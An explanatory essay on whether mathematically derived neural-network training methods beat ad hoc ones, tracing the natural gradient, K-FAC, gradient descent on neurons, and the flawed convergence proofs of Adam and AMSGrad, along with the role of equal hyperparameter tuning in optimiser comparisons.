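# Do mathematically principled training methods outperform ad hoc ones over time?

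## What counts as a derived training method, and what counts as winning?

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, until it performs a task well. A training method is a rule for making these adjustments. Some researchers derive the rule mathematically, from an objective they write down or a theorem they prove. Others try a change and keep it if the model improves. Researchers have argued for at least thirty years about which approach produces better methods. The argument matters in practice for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, because the methods that shape a model's behaviour come from both approaches.

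### The basic quantities

The loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on its training data. If a language model gives probability 0.25 to the word that actually comes next, its loss on that word is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39; at probability 0.5, the loss is about 0.69. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. If raising a parameter by 0.001 raises the loss by 0.002, that parameter's slope is 2. Training moves each parameter against its slope, and the learning rate sets how far. With a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, the parameter goes down by 0.02.

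The simplest rule of this kind is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, write as

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ ∇ℓ(θₜ)

θ stands for the parameters, η for the learning rate and ∇ℓ for the gradient of the loss, which in practice is estimated from a random sample of the data. An optimiser is a rule for turning gradients into steps, and most optimisers build on SGD. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to the new one. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large its gradients have been. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, adds weight decay to Adam, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. A hyperparameter is any setting the experimenter picks before training, such as the learning rate.

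In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for what it does. A policy is the probability distribution over actions that the model produces in a given situation. For a language model the actions are next tokens (words or pieces of words), so a policy might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is". The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average in the same situation. If replies to some request earn 6 points on average and replies that open with an example earn 8, opening with an example has an advantage of 2. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another by summing p·ln(p/q) over all outcomes, where p and q are the probabilities that the first and second distributions give each outcome. The order of the two distributions matters. If a model used to give two replies a probability of 0.5 each and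 now gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence of the new policy from the old is about 0.37, and the divergence of the old from the new is about 0.51.

### From derived to ad hoc

A derived method is a training method whose update rule follows from a stated objective, theorem or symmetry. An ad hoc method is one that people adopted because it worked in trials, even if someone explained later why it works. These are the ends of a scale, and most methods in use fall between them.

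Momentum is close to the derived end. As Choi and colleagues recount, it provably converges faster than SGD near the minimum of a smooth, strongly convex function, roughly a bowl with a single lowest point. That proof is part of momentum's grounding, or theoretical support, which can also come from an invariance, a bound or an exact equivalence. But a neural network's loss is not shaped like a bowl, so the proof does not show how well momentum will work on a neural network.

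The small constant ε in Adam has the opposite history. Adam's designers added it to the denominator only to prevent division by zero, and most people leave it at 10⁻⁸. Later writers interpreted it as a damping term that steadies the step, or as a limit on how far one step may go. Under either interpretation, the best value should depend on the problem. When Choi and colleagues tuned ε on four tasks, the best values spanned ten orders of magnitude, and their best image classifier, trained with a close relative of Adam, used ε = 9475.

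Methods also move along the scale after publication. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, builds on a derived method and has been altered many times since. Muon, a recent optimiser that works on whole matrices of parameters at once, is a contested case because researchers disagree about how much of its success the mathematics explains. Explanations after the fact may be getting more common. The Gradient's *Shape, Symmetries, and Structure* argues that mathematics in machine learning is shifting from guaranteeing performance to explaining what experimenters have already seen, much as in physics.

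A theoretical explanation built after a method has succeeded adds grounding, but it is weaker evidence that theory is a good guide than a derivation made before the experiments. The earlier derivation could have turned out wrong, because it was made without knowing the results.

### The dispute over alchemy

In 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman, who had been refereeing papers for NIPS, the main neural network conference, complained about their growing emphasis on mathematical theory, which he thought was not critical to the development of machine learning. Among his examples was that statisticians took up the theory of time series spectra, by Norbert Wiener and others, only after John Tukey had worked out heuristic ways to estimate a spectrum. Breiman allowed that theory could be useful, and credited approximation theory with suggesting a method for fitting functions to noisy data.

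Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht made nearly the reverse complaint in 2017, when the same conference gave an award to an older paper of theirs. Rahimi gave the speech and compared machine learning to alchemy, because researchers relied on methods that nobody could explain. As Live Science's *Google AI Expert* relates the comparison, alchemists believed they could transmute metals and cure diseases with leeches. Rahimi made the strongest claim on this side when he argued that alchemy is fine for a photo-sharing service, but that AI had become too important to society for people to build it that way.

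In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called the charge insulting and wrong. He agreed that understanding is good but argued that it usually follows invention, citing the telescope, which came before optics, and the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics. His strongest claim is that machine learning researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods with proofs because the networks had no guarantee of convergence, even though they already worked well in many situations. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

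That is one participant's account of the decade, and his list of inventions is selective. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, by contrast, Nguyen argues that reliable technology typically comes from theoretical understanding, citing rocketry and drug design. But Nguyen agrees with LeCun that deep learning has advanced mainly through experiment and benchmark performance. The essay distinguishes epistemic rigor, which concerns establishing scientific knowledge, from operational rigor, which concerns systems that perform reliably in use. This distinction clarifies much of the 2017 quarrel, since Rahimi was asking for epistemic rigor and LeCun was pointing to the success of operational rigor.

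Rahimi's remedy was also less theoretical than his speech might suggest. In 2018 he and several colleagues proposed that researchers remove the parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works, and run basic sanity tests on its results. Researchers can do both without proving a theorem, but they need a clearer idea of what it means for one method to beat another.

### Four measures of success

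Most papers report best performance, which is the result after someone has chosen good hyperparameters. Even by this measure, which method wins depends on what the comparison holds fixed. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, trained small language and image models with Muon and with AdamW on a single graphics processor. Given equal data, Muon reached a lower test loss in all 20 matched pairs of runs. Given equal time, it kept its lead on images but lost on language, where AdamW's average loss over the run was 3 to 7 percent better. Muon lost there because its update took 56 to 70 percent of the training time, against 6 to 9 percent for AdamW. Better code could change that result without any change to the mathematics. Larger experiments suggest that it does, since the extra time per step can fall below 10 percent.

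A method's hyperparameter sensitivity is how much its results depend on tuning for each task. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) measures this by rescaling scores so that tasks are comparable, then taking the average score with the best settings for each task and subtracting the average score of the best single setting. Suppose setting A scores 1.0 on one task and 0.2 on another, while setting B scores 0.5 and 0.8. Tuning per task gives an average of 0.9. The best single setting is B, which averages 0.65, so the sensitivity is 0.25.

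Adkins and colleagues applied the measure to PPO in more than 4.3 million runs on five simulated robots. They tried several ways of rescaling the quantities PPO works with, including some that other researchers had recommended for making it easier to tune. Every way of rescaling the advantages raised both the tuned score and the sensitivity, and two raised the sensitivity more than the score. No variant clearly raised the score while lowering the sensitivity. If the researchers had reported only tuned scores, rescaling the advantages would have looked like progress. The five robots are fairly similar, so the numbers may not carry over to other tasks, but the sensitivity was strikingly large for such a narrow range.

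It matters whether a method's advantage lasts at larger scale, because most experiments use models far smaller than those that companies deploy. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared eleven optimisers on language models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, mainly by how many tokens of text each needed to reach a given loss. The best alternatives, including Muon, were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as fast on the largest. Whether a method's advantage shrinks with scale may depend on which version is tested. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again reports a gain of about 10 percent for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, but a gain of 20 to 30 percent for a variant that fixes the norm (the overall size) of weight matrices. That variant also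 finished ahead of AdamW at 8 billion parameters, in a comparison where the experimenters picked the settings of both runs by hand.

The last measure is adoption, or whether people who pay for large training runs use the method. Wen and colleagues list several optimisers whose inventors reported speedups of 1.4 to 3 times over AdamW. In 2025 they could name one notable case of adoption in a large model, Kimi K2, which used a variant of Muon. Adoption reflects practical drawbacks that don't show up in small experiments. It also reflects habit and distrust, and Wen and colleagues attribute part of the slow uptake to comparisons that gave practitioners little reason for confidence. Wide use is therefore fair evidence that a method works, but less popular methods may work too.

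### Why comparisons need equal tuning

The result of comparing two training methods depends partly on how well each method's hyperparameters were chosen. Equal tuning means putting the same effort into choosing them for every method. Without it, a method may win only because its hyperparameters were tuned more.

Many papers on new optimisers took their AdamW baseline from the published recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. When Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe, for a model of 100 million parameters, AdamW became up to twice as fast, the same speedup claimed for several of the new optimisers. Giving both methods identical settings doesn't make the comparison fair, because the best settings can differ. In the study, the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for Lion, another optimiser. The result can also depend on when the comparison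 is made, because the loss curves of two optimisers can cross late in training as the learning rate falls.

Earlier rankings have disappeared or reversed for the same reason. In 2017 Wilson and colleagues reported that Adam gave worse results than SGD on every task they tried. Choi and colleagues reran one of those experiments with the original code and saw the same gap. When they tuned momentum and ε as well as the learning rate, all four optimisers reached nearly the same test error. In another published comparison, Adam ranked behind momentum at first but ahead of it after fuller tuning.

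Choi and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect this. With a very large ε and a matching learning rate, Adam behaves almost exactly like momentum, so a perfectly tuned Adam cannot do worse than momentum. The prediction held on every task they tested, within the margin of error, a modest success for theory. But it assumes perfect tuning. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) points out that such a hierarchy of optimizers doesn't show how easy the right settings are to find, and someone limited to five runs may still do better with the less general method.

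Reinforcement learning has the same problem. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that learn only from recorded behaviour. It compared the originally recommended settings, or the closest available, with settings tuned for the study. On 49 shared datasets, the tuning reversed the order of two well-known algorithms, IQL and BCQ. Plain imitation of the recorded actions, often near the bottom of published rankings, became much more competitive, though no algorithm performed best everywhere.

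Equal effort is hard to define exactly. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine groups of settings that a strong AdamW baseline should tune, from the learning rate to numerical precision, and recommends comparable budgets across optimisers. But the same number of trials may cover very different shares of what each method could do, as Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge about their own benchmark. They gave Muon and AdamW 23 candidate settings each. A randomly picked setting performed on average 13.7 percent worse than the best candidate for Muon, and 7.5 percent worse for AdamW. With ten picks, the gap fell below 1 percent for both. The size of the tuning budget can therefore change how attractive a method looks, even when both methods get the same budget.

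Some of the inequality never appears in a paper. Inventors know their own method well and may give the baseline less care, which favours the new method. An established method benefits from years of other people's trials, which have shaped its default settings and the ranges that experimenters search. Luck also affects the results. The benchmark *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020) tuned two optimisers a second time, changing only the random seeds, and found that the search sometimes settled on different hyperparameters and that such a repeat can change the ranking on individual tasks.

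## Did the natural gradient deliver what its derivation promised?

The natural gradient is a good first case because it was derived long before anyone could test it on a large neural network. Shun-ichi Amari, a founder of information geometry (the study of families of probability distributions as curved spaces), published the standard account in 1998. Like SGD, his method goes downhill by the steepest route, but it measures the length of a step differently.

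### Steepest descent in the space of predictions

The steepest direction is the one that lowers the loss most for a step of a given length. SGD measures length by how much the parameters change. But changing one parameter by 0.01 may barely affect a network's predictions, while changing another by the same amount affects them a great deal. Amari instead measured length by how much the predictions change, using the KL divergence between the new and old predictions.

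For a small step d, this divergence is approximately ½ dᵀFd, where F is the Fisher information matrix. F has one row and one column for each parameter. To calculate an entry, you draw outputs from the model's own predictions, find the slope of each output's log probability with respect to each of the entry's two parameters, multiply the two slopes, and average the products over the outputs. A large diagonal entry means that the predictions are sensitive to the corresponding parameter.

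The best step is the one that lowers the loss most for a fixed value of ½ dᵀFd. The customary derivation, as *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) describes it, handles this constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a price on moving the predictions. If the multiplier is 1/η, the quantity to minimise is

∇ℓ(θ)ᵀd + dᵀFd / (2η)

The first term is the expected change in the loss and the second is the cost of moving the predictions. The slope of the whole expression with respect to d is ∇ℓ(θ) + Fd/η. Setting this to zero gives the natural gradient step:

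d = −η F⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ)

The natural gradient step is the SGD step with the gradient multiplied by a matrix called a preconditioner, in this case the inverse of the Fisher matrix. It shortens the step in directions where the predictions are sensitive to changes in the parameters and lengthens it where they are not. Researchers use the same step in reinforcement learning to limit how far a policy moves.

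### The promise of invariance

The derivation's main promise is that the result doesn't depend on which numbers are used to describe the model (its parameterisation). To see why this matters, suppose a model of a coin gives heads a probability p of 0.1, while half of the tosses in the data are heads. The average loss is −0.5 ln p − 0.5 ln(1 − p), and its slope at p = 0.1 is −4.44. With a step size of 0.1, an ordinary gradient step raises p to 0.544.

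The model could instead store the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which start at −2.197. The slope of the loss with respect to the log-odds is p − 0.5, or −0.4. An ordinary step raises the log-odds by only 0.04, which takes p to 0.104. This version of the model barely moves, while the other overshoots the target with the same coin, data and step size.

The natural gradient nearly removes the difference between the two versions. The Fisher information is 1/(p(1 − p)) = 11.1 for p and p(1 − p) = 0.09 for the log-odds. Dividing each slope by its Fisher information gives −0.4 for p and −4.44 for the log-odds. The natural step then takes p to 0.140 in the first version and 0.148 in the second. With a step size of 0.01, the results are 0.1040 and 0.1041. Ordinary gradient steps of that size still move p more than 100 times as far in the first version as in the second.

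The small remaining gap matters in practice. Martens (2014) proved in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* that the invariance is exact only for infinitesimal steps, or when one set of parameters is a linear rescaling of the other, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Real training takes larger steps. If the coin model takes a natural step of size 1, the version that stores p lands exactly on the target of 0.5, while the version that stores the log-odds overshoots to 0.904. It overshoots because the Fisher information for the log-odds rises from 0.09 to 0.25 on the way to the target, but the step uses 0.09 throughout.

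The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to the diagonal of F and shortens the step most where F is small. With λ = 0.1, the version that stores the log-odds reaches 0.477. The version that stores p reaches 0.496, because its F is 11.1 and adding 0.1 hardly changes it. Damping therefore makes large steps safer but brings back some dependence on the parameterisation.

Martens argued that the geometric derivation also has a larger gap, because it gives no obvious reason why a natural gradient step should lower the loss more than an ordinary one. He proposed instead that the natural gradient works because it approximates a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss, or how quickly its slope changes. Newton's method, the best known of these, multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For the losses that most networks use,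 the Fisher matrix equals the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix, a well-established approximation of the Hessian that never treats curvature as negative. On this view, the natural gradient needs damping for the same reason that other second-order methods do.

Amari's other well-known result is that the stochastic natural gradient is "Fisher efficient". Roughly, as the data grow without limit, its estimates become as precise as those of any unbiased method. Martens found this less impressive than it sounds, because he showed that plain SGD reaches the same long-run speed on a bowl-shaped quadratic loss if you average its parameters over the course of training. Second-order methods such as the natural gradient do recover faster from a bad starting point, which may matter more when the number of steps is limited.

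### Making the matrix affordable

The number of entries in the Fisher matrix is the square of the number of parameters. A network of ten layers, each with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, has 10 million weights, so its Fisher matrix has 10¹⁴ entries and would fill about 400 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Inverting the matrix is even less practical, because the work grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

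In *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, Martens and Grosse (2015) replaced the Fisher matrix with a layer-by-layer approximation called K-FAC. On a single example, the slope of the loss with respect to a weight is the value of the input it connects from times the slope of the loss with respect to the output it connects to. The Fisher entry for two weights in a layer is therefore an average of products of four numbers, two inputs and two output slopes. K-FAC averages the product of the inputs and the product of the output slopes separately, then multiplies the two averages.

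The result is a pair of small matrices for each layer, A for the inputs and G for the output slopes. In the example network each is 1,000 by 1,000. Their Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, takes the place of the layer's part of F. Its inverse requires only the inverses of A and G. The simplest version of K-FAC also ignores the links between different layers. If W is the layer's weight matrix, with one row for each output, the step is

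ΔW = −η G⁻¹ ∇ℓ(W) A⁻¹

The factors for all ten layers take up about 80 megabytes. Martens and Grosse reported that an update takes at most several times as much computation as an SGD update. Later optimisers such as Shampoo and Muon also treat each layer's weights as a matrix.

The saving comes from replacing an average of products with a product of averages, and the two generally differ. If the input product and the slope product are both 1 on half of the examples and both 3 on the other half, the average of their products is 5, but the product of their averages is 4. Martens and Grosse called this a major approximation and doubted that any realistic assumptions would make it exact. They relied instead on a check in a small digit-recognition network, where the approximation reproduced the coarse structure of the exact matrix.

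Damping caused more trouble. Martens and Grosse found that adding λ to the diagonal of the combined matrix, which works reasonably well with the exact Fisher, never gave steps of comparable quality with K-FAC. By trial and error they arrived at a scheme that adds a constant to A and to G separately and then rescales the step using the exact Fisher. Damping each factor separately can have a much stronger effect. Suppose A is 10 and G is 0.001 in some direction, so their product is 0.01. Ordinary damping with λ = 0.01 raises this to 0.02. Adding √λ, or 0.1, to each factor gives 10.1 × 0.101, or about 1.02, which makes the step about fifty times shorter than ordinary damping does. K-FAC was a derived method with an ad hoc component, and later experiments showed how much its performance depended on that component.

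### The empirical Fisher

Many people who implement natural gradient methods take another shortcut. F is defined using outputs drawn from the model's own predictions, which takes extra computation. The "empirical Fisher" uses the correct answers in the training data instead, so it needs little computation beyond the ordinary gradient. K-FAC's designers avoided it, but other programmers have since rewritten K-FAC to use it. Adam's designers also described their scale factors as an approximation to the diagonal of the Fisher matrix.

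Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, argued that the empirical Fisher can lose the curvature information that justifies the method. In the coin example, with the log-odds as the parameter, the slope has a size of 0.9 for heads and 0.1 for tails. The true Fisher averages the squares of these using the model's probabilities, 0.1 for heads and 0.9 for tails, and gets 0.09, which is also the exact curvature of the loss. The empirical Fisher weights the squares equally, because half of the tosses are heads, and gets 0.41. The resulting step is less than a quarter as long as it would be with the true Fisher.

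The empirical Fisher can also be too small, which makes the steps too large. In an example from Martens, a model predicts a number θ and assumes that the data scatter around it with a variance of 1, but the only data point is 0. The loss is θ²/2, and both its curvature and the true Fisher are 1 everywhere. The empirical Fisher is the squared slope, θ², which shrinks to zero as θ approaches the correct value of 0. With θ = 0.1 and a step size of 0.1, a natural gradient step moves θ to 0.09, while a step using the empirical Fisher moves it to −0.9.

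Defenders of the empirical Fisher argue that it approaches the true Fisher near a minimum if the model fits the data well. Kunstner and colleagues answered that this requires strong additional assumptions, which practical problems are unlikely to meet, and that it does not justify using the empirical Fisher earlier in training. They found that even on simple linear regression, the empirical Fisher distorted the direction of the steps and did worse than ordinary gradient descent.

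Kunstner and colleagues didn't dispute that methods built on the empirical Fisher often work. They suggested that these methods may succeed by adapting to batch-to-batch noise in the gradient rather than to curvature. If so, people have been crediting the natural gradient with successes that have a different cause.

### The approximation that beat the original

If K-FAC works because it approximates the natural gradient, the exact natural gradient should do at least as well. *Gradient Descent on Neurons and its Link to Approximate Second-Order Optimization* (Benzing, 2022) tested this on problems small enough for the natural gradient to be calculated exactly. In the main experiments, Benzing trained a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small images of clothing. He tuned each method separately and kept the step size and damping constant during each run. K-FAC reached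 a training loss about 10 to 20 times lower than the exact natural gradient calculated from batches of the data.

K-FAC kept its lead over the natural gradient when Benzing restricted it to the same data, which counts against the explanation that K-FAC does better because it averages its matrices over many batches and so draws on more data. It also kept its lead when the natural gradient used as many as 4,000 examples to estimate F. In the strictest test, Benzing cut the training set to 1,000 images and used all of them at every step, so the gradient, the Fisher matrix and its inverse were all exact. This time the natural gradient beat ordinary first-order training, as its supporters would expect, but K-FAC still beat the natural gradient by a wide margin.

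Ignoring the links between layers doesn't explain K-FAC's advantage over the natural gradient either. K-FAC still performed better on a single-layer network, which has no such links, and it outperformed a version of the natural gradient that also ignored them.

The difference came from the damping that Martens and Grosse had found by trial and error. When Benzing replaced it with ordinary damping, K-FAC performed about as well as SGD. A large constant added to G makes G act almost like a single number, which changes the length of the step but not its direction. The update is then close to

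ΔW = −η ∇ℓ(W) A⁻¹

Benzing showed that this rule has its own derivation, as gradient descent on neurons. Ordinary gradient descent works out how each weight should change. Gradient descent on neurons instead works out how the outputs of a layer's neurons should change on each example, then uses least squares to find the weights that come closest to producing those changes. With one weight and an input of 10, an ordinary step changes the output 100 times as much as it would with an input of 1. Gradient descent on neurons changes the output by the same amount in both cases, because it corrects for the size of the input. The matrix A depends only on a layer's inputs, so the rule uses no information about the curvature of the loss.

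To check whether this resemblance explained K-FAC's success, Benzing followed K-FAC through its training runs and measured what each step would have achieved without G. The steps without G lowered the loss on the current batch at least as much as K-FAC's own steps. When used by itself to train networks, gradient descent on neurons usually beat K-FAC, including on a larger image network, and a version that needed less computation ran about 1.5 times as fast per update. The exception was autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and reconstruct their inputs, where K-FAC did slightly better.

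These are strong controls, but they come from small image tasks, and Benzing tuned and compared the methods on training loss. The advantage usually carried over to accuracy on new images. The experiments can't show whether the explanation holds for large language models.

In *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning*, Zhang, Moniri and colleagues (2025) found the same ranking on a different kind of problem. They generated data with 100 inputs and 15 outputs, related through 8 hidden features, and trained small linear networks to find those features. They then tested the learned features on a second task with the same hidden features. Several methods reduced the training loss, but K-FAC came closest to the true features and did best on the second task, ahead of SGD, Adam and the natural gradient itself.

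Zhang and colleagues also arrived at K-FAC's matrices without trying to approximate the Fisher. They started from a problem SGD has when some inputs vary more than others. Suppose a network has to learn which direction in its inputs determines the answer, where half of the inputs have a variance of 1.9 and the rest have a variance of 0.1. Their formula implies that even with unlimited data, the direction SGD finds in its first step has a correlation of only about 0.74 with the true one. Multiplying by A⁻¹ corrects for the unequal variances and brings the correlation to 1.

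For linear networks, a version of K-FAC that starts close to the solution provably makes progress at a rate that doesn't depend on how unevenly the features affect the outputs. SGD can slow down when those effects are uneven. If the strongest feature has 100 times the weight of the weakest, measured by the eigenvalues that govern the problem, SGD can in the worst case keep at least 96 percent of its error at each step. This proof justifies K-FAC better than closeness to F does, because it concerns the features that a network learns. But it covers only two-layer models, and it came ten years after K-FAC, when the method was already known to work.

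### How much credit the derivation deserves

The natural gradient's supporters have usually claimed that it is a good method and that K-FAC is good because it approximates the natural gradient. Benzing's strictest test supports the first claim, since the exact natural gradient beat ordinary first-order training. Two independent sets of experiments count against the second. If K-FAC's success came from its closeness to the natural gradient, methods closer to the natural gradient should perform better, but both sets found the reverse ranking.

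Martens gave a partial defence eight years before Benzing's paper. He pointed out that the Gauss-Newton matrix works better than the exact Hessian for training networks, even though theories of behaviour near a minimum favour the Hessian. He suggested that a matrix which tends to overstate the curvature produces cautious steps that stay reliable over longer distances. If that is right, it's less surprising that a cruder matrix than F does better still. I would accept this as a defence of second-order methods in general, but it weakens the case for the natural gradient's derivation, because if a less accurate matrix can be the better choice, closeness to F is no longer a good reason to choose one. Martens himself listed the lack of a full explanation among the open problems.

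Martens's side could also reply that Benzing's experiments kept the damping constant. Martens held that no single damping strength λ suits a whole training run, because the shape of the loss changes during training, and that a good method should keep adjusting λ. Benzing therefore tested the exact natural gradient without an adjustment that Martens considers crucial. But K-FAC also ran with constant damping, so the reply works only if constant damping hurts the exact method more.

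Nagwekar (2025), who also worked on the 2025 experiments, offers a further explanation in *Towards Guided Descent*. The curvature of a neural network can differ between directions by a factor of a billion or more. Inverting the curvature matrix exactly then magnifies any noise in it, while a cruder approximation may smooth the noise away. This could explain much of K-FAC's advantage in ordinary training, where each batch gives a noisy estimate. It can't explain all of it, because K-FAC also had an advantage when Benzing used all 1,000 images at every step, which left no sampling noise.

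The derivation has a better claim to credit for the discovery of K-FAC. Martens and Grosse found the matrices A and G by working out the structure of the Fisher matrix, and A turned out to be the useful one. Other researchers later reached similar update rules from different starting points, but the Fisher matrix led to a practical method years before anyone had a convincing account of why that method worked.

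Hessian-free optimisation, which Martens introduced in 2010, uses the exact Gauss-Newton matrix with damping that adapts during training. *Revisiting natural gradient for deep networks* (Pascanu and Bengio, 2013) showed how it connects to the natural gradient. Martens and Grosse estimated that it needs only about 100 updates on most problems, against 10,000 to 100,000 for methods that use only the diagonal of the curvature matrix. But each update can take hundreds of inner steps, each requiring about as much computation as a gradient. At 200 inner steps per update, 100 updates take as much computation as roughly 20,000 gradients, and most of the saving disappears. A well-controlled comparison between Hessian-free optimisation and K-FAC could help to settle how much using the exact curvature helps, but Benzing found none in 2022.

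## Why did Adam survive the discovery that its convergence proof was wrong?

Most people who train large neural networks use Adam or its variant AdamW rather than the natural gradient or K-FAC. Adam combines a mathematically derived method with a heuristic from a lecture, and its inventors published it in 2014 with a proof that it converges. In 2018 other researchers showed that the proof was wrong and gave a simple problem on which Adam fails. People kept using Adam, and theorists took several more years to explain why it usually worked.

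### From AdaGrad to Adam

John Duchi, Elad Hazan and Yoram Singer derived AdaGrad in 2011 from a bound on regret, a quantity from the theory of online learning. In online learning, an algorithm chooses parameters θₜ, then receives a loss function fₜ, and repeats this for T steps. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed parameters θ*:

R(T) = Σ [fₜ(θₜ) − fₜ(θ*)]

In neural network training, each fₜ is the loss on one batch of data. If the regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per step goes to zero, and the algorithm eventually does as well on average as the best fixed choice.

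Suppose the losses are convex (bowl-shaped or straight) and a parameter starts at a distance D from its best value. With a fixed learning rate η, gradient descent on that parameter adds at most this much to the regret:

D²/(2η) + (η/2) Σ gₜ²

Here gₜ is the parameter's slope at step t. The bound is smallest when η = D/√(Σ gₜ²). Nobody knows the future slopes, so AdaGrad uses the sum so far, and it leaves D to the user as an overall learning rate. AdaGrad divides the next step by about 10 for a parameter whose slope was 1 at each of 100 steps, but only by about 1 for a parameter whose slope was 1 once and 0 otherwise. This helps a model learn from rare features, such as uncommon words.

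AdaGrad's sum of squared gradients never shrinks, so its steps keep getting shorter and often become too short before a neural network is fully trained. In a 2012 lecture for an online course, Tijmen Tieleman and Geoffrey Hinton proposed RMSProp, which replaces the sum with a moving average. RMSProp was a heuristic with no regret bound. Kingma and Ba (2014) then created Adam by adding momentum and a correction for the early steps.

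| Method | Running quantities | Update |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGrad | sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + gₜ² | θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ / √sₜ |
| RMSProp | vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ² | θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ / √vₜ |
| Adam | mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ, with vₜ as in RMSProp | θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε) |

The hyperparameters β₁ and β₂ set how slowly old gradients lose their weight. A squared gradient loses half its weight in about 690 steps with β₂ = 0.999, and in about 14 with β₂ = 0.95. The hats mark the correction, which divides mₜ by 1 − β₁ᵗ and vₜ by 1 − β₂ᵗ. Without it, vₜ would be far too small at first, because both averages start at zero. RMSProp, which lacks this correction, would take a first step about 32 times the learning rate with β₂ = 0.999.

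### The error in the proof

Kingma and Ba's theorem stated that Adam's regret grows no faster than √T, which matches the best known bounds for convex problems. It assumed convex losses, bounded gradients, a learning rate that falls as 1/√t, and a β₁ that decays towards zero, although most people keep β₁ constant. Kingma and Ba wrote that the analysis did not apply to non-convex problems, which include training neural networks. They tested one prediction on a convex problem, classifying film reviews by which of 10,000 words they contain. Adam learned as fast as AdaGrad, and both learned much faster than SGD with momentum, as theory suggests for data with rare features.

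Reddi, Kale and Kumar found the error in Adam's convergence proof in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2018, revised 2019). The proof relies on √vₜ/ηₜ never decreasing, which means that a parameter's effective learning rate never rises. This is true of SGD and AdaGrad, but in Adam vₜ can fall after a large gradient has passed, and the effective learning rate then rises. *Machine Learning* (2025), a lecture note, still repeats the original claim that Adam's regret is of order √T.

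### A problem on which Adam goes the wrong way

Reddi and colleagues' simplest counterexample has one parameter, x, which must stay between −1 and 1. The loss cycles through Cx, −x and −x, where C is greater than 2. With C = 3, the three losses add up to 3x − x − x = x, so the best choice is x = −1 and the worst is x = 1.

SGD moves x by −3η, +η and +η, a net movement of −η per cycle in the right direction. For Adam, Reddi and colleagues switched momentum off and set β₂ = 1/(1 + C²), which is 0.1 here. After a few cycles, vₜ settles into a repeating pattern of about 8.21, 1.72 and 1.07. Dividing each slope by the square root of the matching value gives these movements:

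- For the slope of 3, x moves by −3η/2.86 = −1.05η.
- For the first slope of −1, x moves by +η/1.31 = +0.76η.
- For the second slope of −1, x moves by +η/1.04 = +0.97η.

The net movement is +0.68η, so Adam drifts to x = 1 and stays near it. Its regret is at least 2 per cycle however long it runs, and a decaying learning rate doesn't help.

Adam fails here because the large gradient immediately raises vₜ, which shortens its own step. vₜ has mostly decayed by the time the small gradients arrive, so their steps are almost full length. AdaGrad avoids this because it gives every past gradient equal weight, so it divides all three gradients by nearly the same number. Something similar could happen in real training if a few rare batches carry large, informative gradients.

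Nobody trains networks with β₂ = 0.1, but Reddi and colleagues also proved that for any fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, Adam fails on some sequence of this kind. The usual settings meet this condition, since β₁ is usually 0.9 and the square roots of the usual β₂ values, 0.999 and 0.95, are about 0.9995 and 0.975. In one of their experiments, the slope was 1,010 once every 101 steps and −10 otherwise, and Adam went to the wrong end with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99.

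### AMSGrad and the flaw in its own proof

Reddi and colleagues proposed a repair called AMSGrad, which divides by the largest value that vₜ has reached so far:

v̂ₜ = max(v̂ₜ₋₁, vₜ)

In the example with C = 3, AMSGrad divides all three slopes by about 2.86, so the net movement is −0.35η, towards the right answer. Reddi and colleagues proved a regret bound for AMSGrad and found that it did better than Adam on logistic regression and on a small image network.

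Reddi and colleagues' proof for AMSGrad was also flawed. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, traced the error to the treatment of β₁, which shrinks over time in the theorem. The proof replaced a changing multiplier with its largest value, on the assumption that this could only raise the total. But a larger multiplier lowers negative terms, and Tran and Le showed numerically that some terms are negative. They found the same error in Kingma and Ba's proof and in three other papers. They repaired the AMSGrad theorem for two common schedules of β₁ and proposed a modified method for the general case. Twelve days after their paper appeared, Reddi and colleagues posted a corrected proof with a bound weaker by a constant factor, so AMSGrad does have the guarantee that Adam lacks.

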